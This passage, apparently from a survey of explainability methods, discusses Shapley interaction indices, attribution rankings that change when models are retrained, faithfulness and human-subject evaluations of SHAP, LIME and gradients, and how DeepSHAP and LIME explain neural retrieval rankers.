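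$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

A positive index means that the players reinforce each other, and a negative one often means that they are redundant. If half of each pair's index is subtracted from the Shapley value of each member, the values and indices together add up to the output. For the ranker $2a + c + 4ab$, the index of a and b is 4, which leaves 2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. These numbers match the coefficients in the scoring rule. For $4a + 2b + c$, all the indices are zero.

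In the example from Létoffé and colleagues, the index is $1 - 1 - 5/4 + 3/4 = -1/2$. Subtracting half of it from each Shapley value leaves 1/4 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$. The Shapley value of zero for $x_1$ is the sum of its own effect, 1/4, and its share of the interaction, $-1/4$. The second-order explanation shows that $x_1$ has an effect, though it still doesn't show that $x_1$ alone guarantees the output.

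The open-source Python library shapiq, which Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes these indices up to a group size the user chooses. It calculates them exactly for small games and estimates them from sampled coalitions for larger ones. The results are still hard to interpret for long inputs, because few people could read a number for every pair of words in a 200-word text.

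Stopping at pairs also means having to choose a rule again. For the earlier bonus of 12 that needs all three words, the rule above gives each pair 6 and each word −2, while the *Shapley–Taylor index*, which has its own axioms, gives each pair 4 and each word 0. Both sets of values add up to 12, but even the sign of a word's own effect can depend on the index.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

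Everything so far concerns a single trained model. People also average the sizes of SHAP values over a dataset to rank features by overall importance, and they often treat the ranking as a fact about the data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this can't work in general when features are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated with one another. They define three properties of a ranking:

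- *Faithful*: whenever a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking places that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of attributions adding up.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a collinear group, some model gives the first a larger attribution and another gives the second a larger one. No ranking can then have all three properties, because a complete ranking must place one of the two features higher and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking contradicts the attributions of at least one model.

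The two models in the copied-input example meet the assumption because their marginal attributions rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Their conditional attributions are stable but leave the inputs tied.

The theorem applies to any attribution method, and Caraker and colleagues say it isn't a criticism of SHAP. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, so the practical question is how often retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data with 30 features, changing the random seed each time. Two features that measure the perimeter and area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. With neural networks, the order of the same pair differed in 40% of comparisons. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP does not explain the neural network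 result, because repeated runs on one fixed network never reversed the pair.

Part of the instability arose because each seed also changed which patients were in the test set. With a fixed test set, the number of feature pairs that changed order more than 10% of the time fell from 162 to 102, out of 435. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause reversals. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but differed clearly in importance, and it changed order in only 2% of comparisons.

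In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose importance order differed in more than two of 20 retrained models. The survey counted reversals in any correlated pair, wherever it ranked, although Caraker and colleagues introduce the figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. Datasets with more features have more chances to contain such a pair. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

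Explanations of single decisions can be unstable too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. The main reason given to 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have depended on which model the lender used.

Their remedy is to average the attributions over many retrained models and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. In synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. For the perimeter and area features, reversals were still at 30% with 25 models. They fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models, so that result may reflect using the same models every time. The average also describes the models as a group, while a refused applicant who wants to know why the lender's model turned them down needs the attributions from that model.

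## Which methods do better in tests of faithfulness, stability and use by people?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a trained network's prediction, so researchers cannot check an explanation directly. They can measure how close it is to the exact Shapley values, but this is enough to judge a method only if Shapley values are what they want. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect tests, and the choice of test often determines which method does best.

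### What each test favours

A *deletion test* removes a prediction's inputs one at a time, highest attribution first, and records the output after each step. A fast fall in the output counts as a sign of faithfulness. An *insertion test* starts with all inputs removed and restores them in the same order, so a fast rise counts as a sign of faithfulness.

Both tests use only the order of the attributions. For the three-word document that scores $2a + c + 4ab$, the Shapley values, the leave-one-out values and LIME's coefficients all put a first, b second and c third, so neither test can separate these methods. The tests also disagree about which order is best:

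| Order | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| a, c, b | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 2, 3, 7 | 4 |

Once a is gone, removing b does not change the output and removing c lowers it by 1, so deletion favours removing c second. Insertion favours adding b second, because adding b when a is already present adds the bonus.

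Guo and colleagues write ten common measures in one notation and prove that a single explanation could be best on all of them. Their proof assumes that adding up the explanation's attributions over each set of inputs ranks the sets correctly by the effect of removing them. No explanation of the three-word document can meet this assumption. Removing b lowers the score more than removing c (by 4 rather than 1), so b needs the larger attribution. But removing a and b lowers it less than removing a and c (by 6 rather than 7), so c needs the larger one.

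Some of the ten measures remove random groups of inputs and correlate each group's total attribution with the change in output. If every group is equally likely and the measure uses Pearson correlation, Banzhaf values get the highest possible score, so Shapley values can score lower even when they are computed exactly.

Tests that measure faithfulness by removing inputs are partly circular, because they favour methods that remove inputs in the same way. Replacing inputs with zeros favours methods that use a reference of zeros, and removing one word at a time favours occlusion, which does the same. The altered inputs may also look nothing like the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual rather than because it has lost information.

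Retraining avoids that last problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes Remove and Retrain, a test by Hooker and colleagues that retrains the model with and without the inputs an explanation ranks highest. The model retrained without those inputs has learned to handle their absence, but it is a different model from the one being explained. In the copied-input example, where the original model uses only $x_1$, removing $x_1$ and retraining does not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the copy. A correct explanation of the original model therefore fails the test. Methods that give credit to every informative input, as conditional Shapley values do, have an advantage in this test.

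Another approach is to build a model whose important inputs are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words from any product review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. The test suited LIME, which also listed ten words per review and fits a sparse linear model. It doesn't show how well LIME would do on a deep network.

Stability tests repeat an explanation with a new random seed, a slightly altered input or a retrained model. Methods that don't use sampling, such as TreeSHAP and plain gradients, tend to do better on these tests. A method that gave every input the same explanation would get a perfect score, so stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness.

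### The first studies with people

In one of three studies with people, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose between the faulty newsgroup classifier described earlier and one trained on cleaned text. The faulty classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from other sources (57.3% against 69.0%). Each version of the study had 100 workers, who each saw six-word explanations of six posts. Workers were good at picking the better classifier in every version of the study, and did better with LIME than with a simple procedure that removes words until the prediction changes.

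In another study, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Ten people made the first round of changes, and two more rounds brought the number of classifiers to 250. Each classifier took about 11 minutes of work in total, and on average they were more accurate than the original on the outside web pages.

In the third study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of huskies and wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without and then with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of the change may come from the second look, because no comparison group looked twice without explanations. Together, the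 studies show that short explanations help people find a fault in a model, but they do not compare LIME with Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee made that comparison a year later, with a different task. They told 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked them to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms. Each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the −3 it adds if it comes second. Another 52 people divided $5 among three men whose joint payment depended on the highest score any of them achieved. People's most common answers matched SHAP much better than LIME or DeepLIFT. But the task favoured SHAP, because Shapley values divide a total and LIME's coefficients don't. It also involved no neural network and no decision about whether to trust a model.

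Lundberg and Lee used a neural network in their digit experiment. For 20 images of the digit 8, they masked the 20% of pixels that each method selected for turning the 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the network's log-odds between the two digits. Estimates closer to the Shapley values did better. However, the sample was small, and the methods explained different quantities. The two versions of DeepLIFT explained the layer before the final softmax, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained the network's output.

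### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered two methods to disagree if they named different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs.

The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on a network that predicts reoffending risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP cannot explain this, because the researchers used all 128 coalitions of the seven features.

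Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, plain gradients and integrated gradients disagreed strongly even on logistic regression, although each can be correct about what it measures.

How closely methods agree also depends on the number and size of the players. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On an image network, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches. But when the players were single pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

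In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the reoffending network and judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were the theory behind a method or its publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). KernelSHAP's popularity here therefore reflects its reputation and is not evidence that it was more faithful.

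*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. Agreement then comes partly from the training, so it is weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

### Recent comparisons on neural networks

Guo and colleagues compared the standard methods on 12 networks for images, text and tables, ranking them on the ten masking measures. Integrated gradients had a better average rank than KernelSHAP on eight of the 12 networks, and KernelSHAP had a better average rank than LIME on seven. These results provide little evidence about Shapley values, because KernelSHAP and LIME each used only ten samples per explanation, too few to fit even one coefficient per word of a film review.

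Their results also illustrate the circularity of masking tests. Occlusion tied for first place on both news classifiers with DeepFaith, which is trained to make its attributions correlate with the effects of masking.

*On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (2026) turned pixels grey in order of attribution and found that SHAP and integrated gradients both worked well on a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a plain feed-forward network.

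Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used larger samples. They trained three MLPs, two tree ensembles and a logistic regression to predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by land and sea. Replacing SHAP's top five features with their averages changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for random features. When they drew the replacement values from the data instead, SHAP's lead over LIME shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4. Both methods clearly found features that the models use, but the gap between them depends on how the replacement values are chosen, so it is weak evidence that SHAP is better.

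*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) averaged results over sets of models with similar accuracy and found that LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP on a rank-based measure of faithfulness. LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63 for house prices, and 0.31 and 0.29 for wine quality, so the scores differed far more between datasets than between methods.

Researchers can also test attributions by changing what happens inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed attributions for 116 internal features of a language model, then *steered* the model by adjusting those features and measured the effects. When an MLP took the features as input, the size of the attributions correlated with the size of the effects at about 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients. Neither method predicted the direction of the effects, as the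 impossibility theorems for attribution methods suggest. When a linear model took the features as input, its weights did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

### Repeated runs and retrained models

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. They measured how far down the ranking the features stayed clearly separated between runs. The study included no neural networks. With random forests, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP on 0% to 36%. On two datasets, SHAP gave almost the same values in every run.

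In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less stability when they drew new background data for each run. They ran KernelSHAP five times with 100 background examples each time, a common choice. One of their models was FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables, trained to predict credit problems from ten features. In 43% of comparisons between two runs, the top feature for the same person was different. The researchers' limit of 1,024 coalitions was enough to cover every coalition of ten features, so the background examples probably caused the differences. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place about 96% of the time.

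The standard measure of such changes, the distance between two lists of attributions, failed to detect the problem. The distance almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues expected from a random model, even where the top three features often changed. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a tiny change can reorder them. Explanations of very confident predictions were not reliably stable either.

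On the ten-feature credit data, replacing the background examples with a few cluster centres made the attributions more stable, because the centres hardly change between runs. But it also changed the baseline against which predictions were explained, and the attributions were three to eight times as far from those computed with the full background as attributions from random samples were. Balfaqih and Arief used 25 such centres in their freight study, so its SHAP results also depend on that choice.

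Retraining generally caused more change than the background sample did on small datasets, as in the breast cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues, and less on large ones.

Balfaqih and Arief measured how much the five most important features overlapped between training runs, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree ensembles but only 0.38 for their baseline MLP, for which two runs typically shared two or three of the five. Each run also used a different split of the data, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training. The MLP's low score may be due more to the network than to SHAP, since networks that rely on different features should have different explanations.

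An easy task can remove most of this variation. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned groups of 100 language models on tasks where a single word determines the correct answer. All the models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation were almost identical. Shuffling the words in the training texts made the explanations slightly less similar.

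*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao et al., 2026) compares how stable SHAP and LIME explanations are when small amounts of noise are added to the inputs of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. SHAP was more stable than LIME on tree models and slightly less stable on a neural network. The researchers suggest that this is because TreeSHAP is exact while KernelSHAP adds sampling noise. But they had only 253 records, and some of the stability scores for tree models are misleading. For some predictions by the boosted-tree model XGBoost, TreeSHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. The researchers added a tiny constant to make the score computable, which turned these empty explanations into equal shares for every feature, so any two of them match perfectly and count as stable.

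### Results by type of model

| Models and task | Test | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neural networks** | | | |
| Digit classifier (Lundberg and Lee) | Masking pixels in 20 images | Better with estimates closer to Shapley values | Shapley methods |
| 12 networks for images, text and tables (Guo and colleagues) | Ten masking measures | Integrated gradients ahead of KernelSHAP on 8 and of LIME on 8 | Integrated gradients, but only ten samples for the others |
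| MLP for images (*On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*) | Deleting pixels | Both did well | SHAP and integrated gradients |
| MLP reading a language model's features (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*) | Steering | Correlation with size of effect 0.28 for both | Tie between SHAP and integrated gradients |
| MLP for malnutrition (Ralinirina and colleagues) | Noise in the input | LIME 0.74, KernelSHAP 0.69 | LIME, narrowly |
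| **Tree models** | | | |
| Random forest and XGBoost for malnutrition (Ralinirina and colleagues) | Noise in the input | TreeSHAP 0.90 and 0.98, LIME 0.70 and 0.66 | TreeSHAP |
| Random forests on four datasets (Conti and colleagues) | 50 repeated runs | SHAP at least as stable in 74% to 100% of cases | SHAP |
| **Mixed or pooled models** | | | |
| Three MLPs, two tree ensembles and a linear model for freight (Balfaqih and Arief) | Deleting the top five features | SHAP 18.3 points, LIME 16.3 | SHAP, narrowly |
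| Sets of similarly accurate models for houses and wine (*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*) | Rank-based faithfulness | LIME 0.71 and 0.31, SHAP 0.63 and 0.29 | LIME, narrowly |

Shapley methods have their clearest advantage in stability on tree models, provided the background data stay fixed. No method is consistently best on neural networks. Integrated gradients does about as well as SHAP in these tests and usually needs far fewer runs of the network than KernelSHAP. LIME is close enough that a different dataset or replacement value could reverse the order. A linear model's weights predicted the direction of a change better than either SHAP or integrated gradients. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did too in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

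Deletion tests can show that an explanation is no better than a random ranking, but they can't show which method is better when the methods have different targets or remove inputs differently. If the model is complex, even an explanation that scores well for one prediction may give the user no information about the model's other predictions, as Günther and colleagues prove for SHAP and gradients.

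### What helped people review cases

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley value functions and also tested whether the standard measures predict what helps people. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and card payments. Each screen showed the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, the four largest attributions with short written reasons. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

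The researchers trained a fast explainer in the same way for each value function to keep the comparison fair. The table gives the odds for clarity relative to the average explanation, and the odds for confidence and accuracy relative to no explanation.

| How missing features are filled in | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
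| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values from the whole range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
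| Examples with a chosen range of model scores | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The method that scored best on the deletion test and the one that scored best on the insertion test were the two that participants found least clear. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

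The deletion scores may still be right about the models, because an explanation can be faithful and yet confuse people. But a developer can't use those scores to choose an explanation for analysts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the scores for debugging.

No value function reliably improved accuracy, although the standard errors on the accuracy figures are around 0.2, so moderate gains or losses remain possible. Participants' confidence rose, most with the conditional version, the altered cases and the averages. The researchers warn of *automation bias*, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. Participants' accuracy fell sharply as the model's error grew, but this may have happened because they followed the model's score or because those cases were harder.

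The audit covered only Shapley values and included no neural networks, so it can't show whether analysts would do better with LIME or gradients, or whether the same pattern holds for neural networks.

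## What happened when DeepSHAP and LIME were both applied to neural retrieval models?

LIME and DeepSHAP should work for search with little change, since a ranker gives each document a single score. Researchers who tried this in 2018 and 2019 first had to decide how to turn a relevance score into a probability for LIME and which reference document to use for DeepSHAP.

### Turning a relevance score into something LIME can fit

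The original LIME explains the probability of a class. A ranker's score has no fixed scale, and a score of 7 may put a document first for one query and outside the first hundred for another. Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, built a search engine that explains its results with LIME. It offers three ways to turn the score $R(q, d')$ of an altered document $d'$ into a probability that the document is relevant to the query $q$:

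- *Top-k binary*: the probability is 1 if $d'$ scores higher than the document in position $k$, and 0 otherwise.
- *Score-based*: the probability is $1 - \frac{R(q,d_1) - R(q,d')}{R(q,d_1)}$, where $d_1$ is the top document, with a maximum of 1. This simplifies to the ratio of the two scores.
- *Rank-based*: the probability is 0 if $d'$ falls out of the top $k$, and otherwise 1 minus its rank divided by $k$.

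The choice changes the explanation. Suppose the three-word document that scores $2a + c + 4ab$ heads a list of three, ahead of documents that score 5 and 2.5, and each altered copy takes the original's place in the list. The last row gives the coefficients of a linear model fitted by least squares, with equal weight on all eight copies. (EXS itself fits a linear support vector machine, a kind of classifier.)

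| Words kept | Ranker's score | Top-k binary | Score-based | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a, b | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| a, c | 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coefficients of a, b, c** | **4, 2, 1** | **0.75, 0.25, 0.25** | **0.57, 0.29, 0.14** | **0.42, 0.25, 0.08** |

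The word b looks as important as c with the binary conversion, twice as important with the score-based one and three times as important with the rank-based one. Only the score-based conversion keeps the proportions of the ranker's scores, but it fails when scores are negative. With a top score of −2, a copy that scores −4 would have a "probability" of 2. The maximum of 1 also hides when a copy scores higher than the top document, so LIME captures less of the effect of words that lower that document's score.

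EXS explains why one document outranks another by using the lower document's score as the threshold. Singh and Anand illustrate both kinds of explanation with the query "Rail Strikes" on a collection of Associated Press news, using 2,000 altered copies. For the top result, "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in its favour and "jimmy" counted against it. In a comparison with another result, the explanation attributed the difference in ranking to "railway" and "union". Singh and Anand did not test whether these explanations were accurate.

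*LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) skips the conversion and fits its linear model directly to the scores, as the survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022) notes. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) implements LIRME with a Lasso penalty, while *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval*, a master's thesis by Agarwal (2024), describes ridge regression as the default.

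Agarwal also describes three ways of altering a document, taken from EXS and LIRME. The first deletes random words. The second splits the text into chunks and keeps each chunk with a set probability. The third picks some of the document's words from the search index and writes each one as many times as it occurred in the original. The third method loses word order, and the index holds only word stems, so it suits rankers that count words better than rankers that process whole sentences.

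Verma and Ganguly proposed checking an explanation's correctness against the words typical of documents people have judged relevant. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) calls this definition of ground truth perhaps LIRME's biggest flaw, because it takes the weights from a simple statistical model of word frequencies. The comparison also takes no account of the ranker. For a short passage about daily life in Thailand, nine of the top ten words in Agarwal's ground truth, including "songkran" and "april", do not occur in the passage, so no correct explanation of its score could name them.

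### Choosing a reference document

For photographs, people often use a plain black image as DeepSHAP's reference input. In *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019) asked what kind of document could serve as the reference for a ranking model.

A ranker has two inputs, and Fernando and colleagues kept the query the same in the reference. The attributions therefore divide the difference between the document's score and the reference document's score for that query. All the credit goes to the document's words and none to the words of the query. They tried five kinds of reference document:

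| Name | Contents of the reference document |
|---|---|
| OOV | Only *out-of-vocabulary* tokens, which stand for words the ranker does not know |
| IDF | Words with low *inverse document frequency*, meaning words that occur in most documents, such as "the" |
| QL | Words with low *query likelihood*, meaning words that are improbable in a language model built from the top 1,000 documents for the query |
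| Collection | A random document from outside the top 1,000 |
| Top-k list | A random document from the bottom of the top 1,000 |

All five references are meant to be irrelevant to the query, so that DeepSHAP can pick out the words that make the real document relevant. But the choice of reference affects how many points DeepSHAP has to divide among the words. A document at the bottom of the top 1,000 probably contains some of the query's words, because the search program retrieved it. If it scores 3 and the document to be explained scores 7, DeepSHAP divides only 4 points, and a query word that both documents contain may receive little credit. With a blank reference that scores 0, DeepSHAP divides all 7 points.

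### What an unknown word means to each ranker

Fernando and colleagues studied three rankers, all of which represent each word by a fixed vector and compare the query's vectors with the document's.

*Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements* (Chios and Verberne, 2020) describes how DRMM, the Deep Relevance Matching Model, sorts these comparisons into a histogram. For each query word, DRMM measures the similarity of every document word to it and counts how many fall into each band of similarity, with a separate band for exact matches. A small network turns each query word's counts into a score, and a second part, the *term gating network*, sets each query word's weight in the total. DRMM does not use the positions of the words in the document.

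The gating weights provide some of the information that DeepSHAP leaves out when the query is fixed. Chios and Verberne displayed them in a chart beside the search results. For the query "Nobel prize winners", "Nobel" had the largest share. People who tried the interface found it more explainable than an ordinary results page, but they were not significantly better at picking out the relevant documents.

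MatchPyramid arranges the similarities in a grid, with query words along one side and document words along the other, and detects patterns in it as an image network would. PACRR-DRMM also starts from a grid. It uses filters of several sizes to find matching phrases, keeps only the few strongest matches for each query word, and combines them much as DRMM does.

A reference made of unknown words is a different thing for each of the three:

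- DRMM removes out-of-vocabulary tokens before it builds the histogram, so the reference is an empty document.
- MatchPyramid represents such a token by a vector of zeros, which it also uses to pad short texts, so the reference looks like blank space.
- PACRR-DRMM represents it by the average of all the vectors in its vocabulary. The reference is then a document that repeats one average word, and that word has some similarity to every query.

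So only DRMM and MatchPyramid received a reference similar to a black image. Differences between the rankers' results for this reference may come from their preprocessing rather than from the networks.

### Overlap between the references

The documents came from Robust04, a test collection of about half a million news articles and 249 queries. Fernando and colleagues used the 50 queries that its organisers had labelled as hard, and explained the top three documents for each. They computed DeepSHAP attributions for every document with each of the five references. They also computed LIME coefficients from 5,000 altered copies of each document, using the score-based conversion from EXS.

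Agreement between two references was measured by dividing the number of words that appeared in both explanations by the number that appeared in either. This overlap was below 50% in most cases for all three rankers. Two explanations can have an overlap below 50% and still share most of their words, since two lists of ten with six words in common have an overlap of 43%. The pair of references that agreed most also varied by ranker. It was OOV and QL for MatchPyramid, and OOV and Collection for PACRR-DRMM.

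One example shows how much the words can change. For the query "cult lifestyles", DRMM scored an article about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. These are the top ten words from each method, in order:

| Method or reference | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| LIME | cult, style, followers, elite, saloon, student, home, members, march, september |
| OOV | cult, followers, black, fraternities, degenerate, sons, academic, american, tried, household |
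| IDF | cult, followers, style, suspects, belong, reappearing, household, black, fraternities, degenerate |
| QL | cult, style, elite, saloon, final, march, friday, september, arms, closed |
| Collection | cult, black, fraternities, degenerate, sons, followers, style, home, household, avoid |
| Top-k list | cult, numbers, english, college, university, fallouts, buccaneers, feudings, activists, troubles |

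Every list starts with "cult". Besides that word, LIME's list shares five words with QL's, three with Collection's, two with IDF's and one with OOV's. The Top-k list shares only "cult" with any of the others. Its "college", "university" and "activists" are sensible words for distinguishing this article from others that mention cults, which is roughly the comparison its reference sets up.

Some of the variation may come from random sampling rather than the kind of reference. Four of the five references use randomly drawn words or documents, and Fernando and colleagues do not report how much the explanation changes between two draws of the same kind. Experiments by Hwang and colleagues suggest that it could change considerably.

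Ties are another likely cause with DRMM. Two words in the same similarity bands are interchangeable in the model, so their exact Shapley values are equal when the reference is empty. A long article may contain dozens of such words, and small errors then determine which of them appear in a top ten.

### Agreement with LIME

To find out which reference was the most accurate, Fernando and colleagues used LIME as a stand-in for the truth. They took LIME's top ten words and counted what fraction of them appeared among DeepSHAP's top 50:

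| Reference | DRMM | MatchPyramid | PACRR-DRMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOV | 0.789 | 0.793 | 0.582 |
| IDF | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.633 |
| QL | 0.894 | 0.765 | 0.643 |
| Collection | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Top-k list | 0.639 | 0.759 | 0.625 |

The study concluded that no reference was consistently best and that the right one depends on the ranker. The results fit this conclusion but support it only weakly. QL came first for two of the three rankers and was only 0.03 behind the leader for MatchPyramid, where all five references were within 0.04 of one another. The study reports no margins of error. Someone who trusted LIME could reasonably use QL for all three rankers.

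LIME was trusted because its linear model predicted the rankers' behaviour on altered documents with 90% to 99% accuracy. That accuracy supports using LIME's coefficients to describe how the score behaves near the document. It doesn't make them the correct values for DeepSHAP, which tries to estimate each word's share of the difference in score from a reference. As with the three-word document, the two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

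The fit was best for PACRR-DRMM, at 99%, but agreement with DeepSHAP was worst there. Accuracy can also be high because removing words rarely changed the ranker's output much, in which case a model that always predicted the same value would do well too. Fernando and colleagues do not report such a model's accuracy.

Counting how many of LIME's ten words appear in DeepSHAP's top 50 is a lenient test. In an article with 200 different words, 50 words chosen at random would contain a quarter of LIME's ten on average, and 100 would contain half. Chios and Verberne note that many Robust04 documents are shorter than 200 words. With DeepSHAP's top 100, the best recall for DRMM rose to 0.955, which is impressive for a long article but much less so for a short one.

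For PACRR-DRMM, going from 50 to 100 words did not change recall, to three decimal places, with any of the references. This is probably because DeepSHAP gave credit to fewer than 50 words, since this ranker discards all but the strongest matches. LIME had to name ten words even if fewer affected the score. The low recall may therefore mean that DeepSHAP missed important words, or that LIME included unimportant ones.

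The comparison also ignored the signs of the attributions. Fernando and colleagues argue that positive and negative have different meanings in the two methods, which is fair, since DeepSHAP's signs are relative to the reference. But ignoring signs means that a word with a positive LIME score and a negative DeepSHAP score can count as agreement. There is some evidence that DeepSHAP gets signs wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023) reports tests in a synthetic setting where the relevant features are known. DeepSHAP located those features well when the test ignored signs, but failed when the test considered only positive or only negative attributions.

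For DRMM, the OOV reference came third in the table for agreement with LIME, even though both treat a missing word the same way. DRMM drops unknown words, so replacing a word with OOV deletes it, as LIME does. If the treatment of missing words were the main source of disagreement, OOV should have matched LIME best, so the difference in targets or DeepSHAP's approximation error probably matters as well. DRMM usually takes the logarithm of its counts, so the first weak match in a band adds more to the logged count than the fiftieth. What a word adds to a nearly empty document, which a Shapley value includes, can therefore differ a good deal from what it adds to a nearly complete one.

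Running KernelSHAP with the same references would have distinguished between these two explanations, because it estimates the same Shapley values without DeepSHAP's shortcuts. The study shows that DeepSHAP's explanations of these rankers depend heavily on the reference and often differ from LIME's. It does not show whether DeepSHAP or LIME was right about any of the documents.

### The same questions on newer rankers

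Transformers, which read each word in its context, have since replaced DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM. In Chios and Verberne's implementation, which scored lower than the published one, DRMM did worse than the keyword formula BM25 on two of three measures. Later studies have returned to most of the questions that Fernando and colleagues raised, but without using DeepSHAP.

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024) also found, in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, that some rankers are harder to explain than others. They used occlusion to find the most important sentence in each of the top ten passages, had the ranker score those sentences alone, and compared the new order with the original. ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT ranked equally well, both scoring 0.69 on a standard measure, but the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.45 for ColBERT and 0.29 for TCT-ColBERT. MonoElectra,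 the most accurate of the four neural rankers, was in between at 0.42. A low correlation does not necessarily mean that occlusion chose the wrong sentence, because a ranker that draws on the whole passage cannot reproduce its order from one sentence.

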